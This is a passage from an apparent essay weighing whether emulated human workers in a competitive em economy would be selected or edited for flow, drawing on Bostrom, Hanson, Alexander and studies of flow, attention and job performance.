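Bostrom objects more radically that an emulation's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Her owner could then give her whichever feelings made her most profitable, and it would hardly matter what sort of person she was when he copied her. Bostrom also warns against inferring that happiness makes workers productive from the fact that most people today say they are fairly happy. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it showed others that a person was healthy and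 popular, which would be of little use to someone working alone. He suggests that the best attitude for most jobs might be "a sullen or anxious fixation on simply getting on with the job".

Bostrom claims only that nobody knows this to be false. He finds it equally possible that the best state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Among 23 competitive video-game players in Harris and colleagues' review, winners reported more anxiety than losers but no more flow. In the German pager study, higher stakes went with more flow but less happiness.

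On the other side, Liu and colleagues compared how well absorption, enjoyment and intrinsic motivation predicted job performance. Enjoyment accounted for 52 per cent of the variation that the three explained together, and absorption for only 27 per cent. This is encouraging because it suggests that an owner who kept the absorption and removed the enjoyment would lose some performance. But the three together explained only 12 per cent of the variation in performance, and people may enjoy their jobs because they are good at them.

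Employers of humans have another reason to avoid making their workers anxious, which is that anxious people fall ill, burn out and resign. Resets would remove much of this reason for employers of emulations. An emulated accountant who would break down after a year of constant worry never reaches that point if her employer restores her every morning.

Fatigue would matter less too. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, so an hour of unbroken work would reduce it by only about 6 per cent. A spur's employer can end her at that point and start a fresh copy, so he has no commercial reason to care whether she could have kept going.

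Alexander expects employers to use something like stimulant drugs, without the physical side effects. If an emulation began to think about philosophy while drafting a contract, her employer would increase the dose. He also fears that employers would control their workers' reward centres directly.

In the even longer run, Bostrom thinks, competition might replace pleasure and pain with more efficient ways of motivating workers, or produce workers who aren't conscious at all. If workers weren't conscious, the selection argument would fail completely, because they couldn't experience flow.

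### Jobs that flow would spoil

Even if flow makes people better at the task in front of them, it may make them worse at everything else. Lingelbach, Vorreuther and colleagues (2025), in *Shielding the Mind With Flow*, had 13 people silently count the rarer of two tones while playing a computer game in which they collected diamonds and avoided enemies. A new enemy appeared every 45 seconds in the easy version and every second in the hard version. In the flow version, the researchers adjusted the number of enemies to suit each player.

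The players reported the most flow and got their best scores in the flow version, but they counted the tones less accurately than in the easy or hard version. The easy version left them attention to spare, and they probably counted better in the hard version because they had partly given up on the game. The experiment was very small, and the overall test of the counting results only narrowly reached statistical significance. The scores are also hard to compare because the versions differed in difficulty as well as in flow. But the result fits what gamblers and chess players say about losing track of their surroundings.

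This would be a serious defect in a job that involves monitoring. Suppose the accountant has to watch for fraud alerts while she hunts for errors. Her work on the ledger is worth £50 an hour, and flow makes her 10 per cent more productive, a gain of £5 an hour. An alert appears once in every hundred hours, and missing one costs £10,000. If flow makes her 6 percentage points more likely to miss an alert, it costs her employer an average of £10,000 × 0.01 × 0.06, or £6 an hour, which is more than the gain in productivity.

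Getting lost in each task would also be a liability in jobs with frequent interruptions, such as receptionist or emergency dispatcher. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people found it hard to switch away from a task that had immersed them and did worse on the next one. In another study they cite, employees who had just been in flow at work did worse on the Stroop test, in which people have to name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself.

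Flow may also make workers worse at checking other people's work, which requires a readiness to doubt. In five small samples, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between flow and risk-taking, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.52. An auditor who feels pleasantly in control may sign off accounts that a more nervous colleague would read again, so Bostrom's anxious worker seems like the better choice for this job.

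Employers of emulations could avoid some of these problems. One copy of the accountant could hunt for errors while in deep flow, and another could watch for alerts. If a spur ends after her task, flow can't make her do the next one badly. Employers of emulations could therefore use more flow in some jobs than employers of humans can, but somebody still has to keep watch, and her employer will want her alert and easy to distract.

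### Jobs too dull or too hard

Other jobs might benefit from flow but not allow it. One commenter on the blog argues that in a crowded economy, emulations would quickly fill the jobs that match their skills and give them clear feedback, and the rest would have to survive on what was left. Another thinks simpler algorithms might do the boring jobs, which would help but might leave people with jobs that are too hard.

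Low wages could make the mismatch worse. A brilliant human accountant costs much more than an average one, so nobody pays her to match invoices. If Hanson is right about wages, every emulated accountant costs little more than the hardware she runs on. An employer then saves almost nothing by giving easy work to someone less able, and the best accountant in a million may spend most of her time on invoices that a trainee could handle. Her owner could charge a fee for each copy to restore some of the price difference. Without such a fee, the same competition that selects flow-prone people would tend to give them work that is too easy.

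Competition might itself make work absorbing. One commenter says he is more likely to be in flow in a squash tournament or a maths test than in training or homework. But an emulation has more to lose than a squash player, since she may not be able to pay for her hardware if she loses her job. Another commenter asks what it is like to lose in such an economy, where nobody adjusts the challenges to people's skills and somebody has to come last. The copies who succeed may well be in flow, but a fair assessment also has to count those who failed before their employers stopped running them.

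### Which version would employers choose?

Selection takes the least extra effort of the four versions, since employers would look for the best workers anyway. They would get some flow-prone people without trying to, though probably fewer than the blog post suggests, and they might also select anxious or obsessive people.

Task matching would pay wherever a better fit raises output by more than it costs to arrange. But adjusting the difficulty may not be enough to produce flow. In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, the challenging demands of a job had almost no correlation with overall flow (0.03), while autonomy had a correlation of 0.40. The strongest correlation, 0.55, was with employees' own initiative, such as redesigning their tasks to be more fun. An employer who wanted these benefits might have to give up some control over how the accountant works, and might find it simpler to edit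 her instead.

An edit that made emulations more prone to flow would appeal to employers if experiments showed that flow causes better work, and such experiments would be easy to run on emulations. Employers would probably want to switch the edit on and off, so that an accountant could be absorbed in the ledger in the morning and answer the phone in the afternoon. This would give her regular breaks from flow, although her employer would time them to suit the work.

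Employers would have little use for a full state lock. An accountant who felt in control when the totals were out by a million would cost her employer money, and so would one who happily kept matching invoices for a shop that had closed. Her employer needs her to notice when something is wrong, and this protects her from the lock. The protection is weakest in simple, repetitive work where software catches every mistake, because he then doesn't need her to notice them.

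The interests of employer and worker differ most clearly over enjoyment. An employer profits from a worker's attention and will pay for her enjoyment only as far as it improves her work. If stimulants or fear can hold her attention as well as flow does, the employer has no financial reason to prefer flow.

Suppose an eager accountant and an anxious one can both do the job, but the anxious one gets 1 per cent more done. Most human employers would not notice the difference, and many would rather work with the eager one. When wages barely cover the hardware, an employer who insists on eager accountants makes a loss while his rivals break even. He could afford to keep them if a law made his rivals do the same, and the law would cost the economy only 1 per cent of its output. If the anxious accountant got 50 per cent more done, every employer would have a strong motive to break the law.
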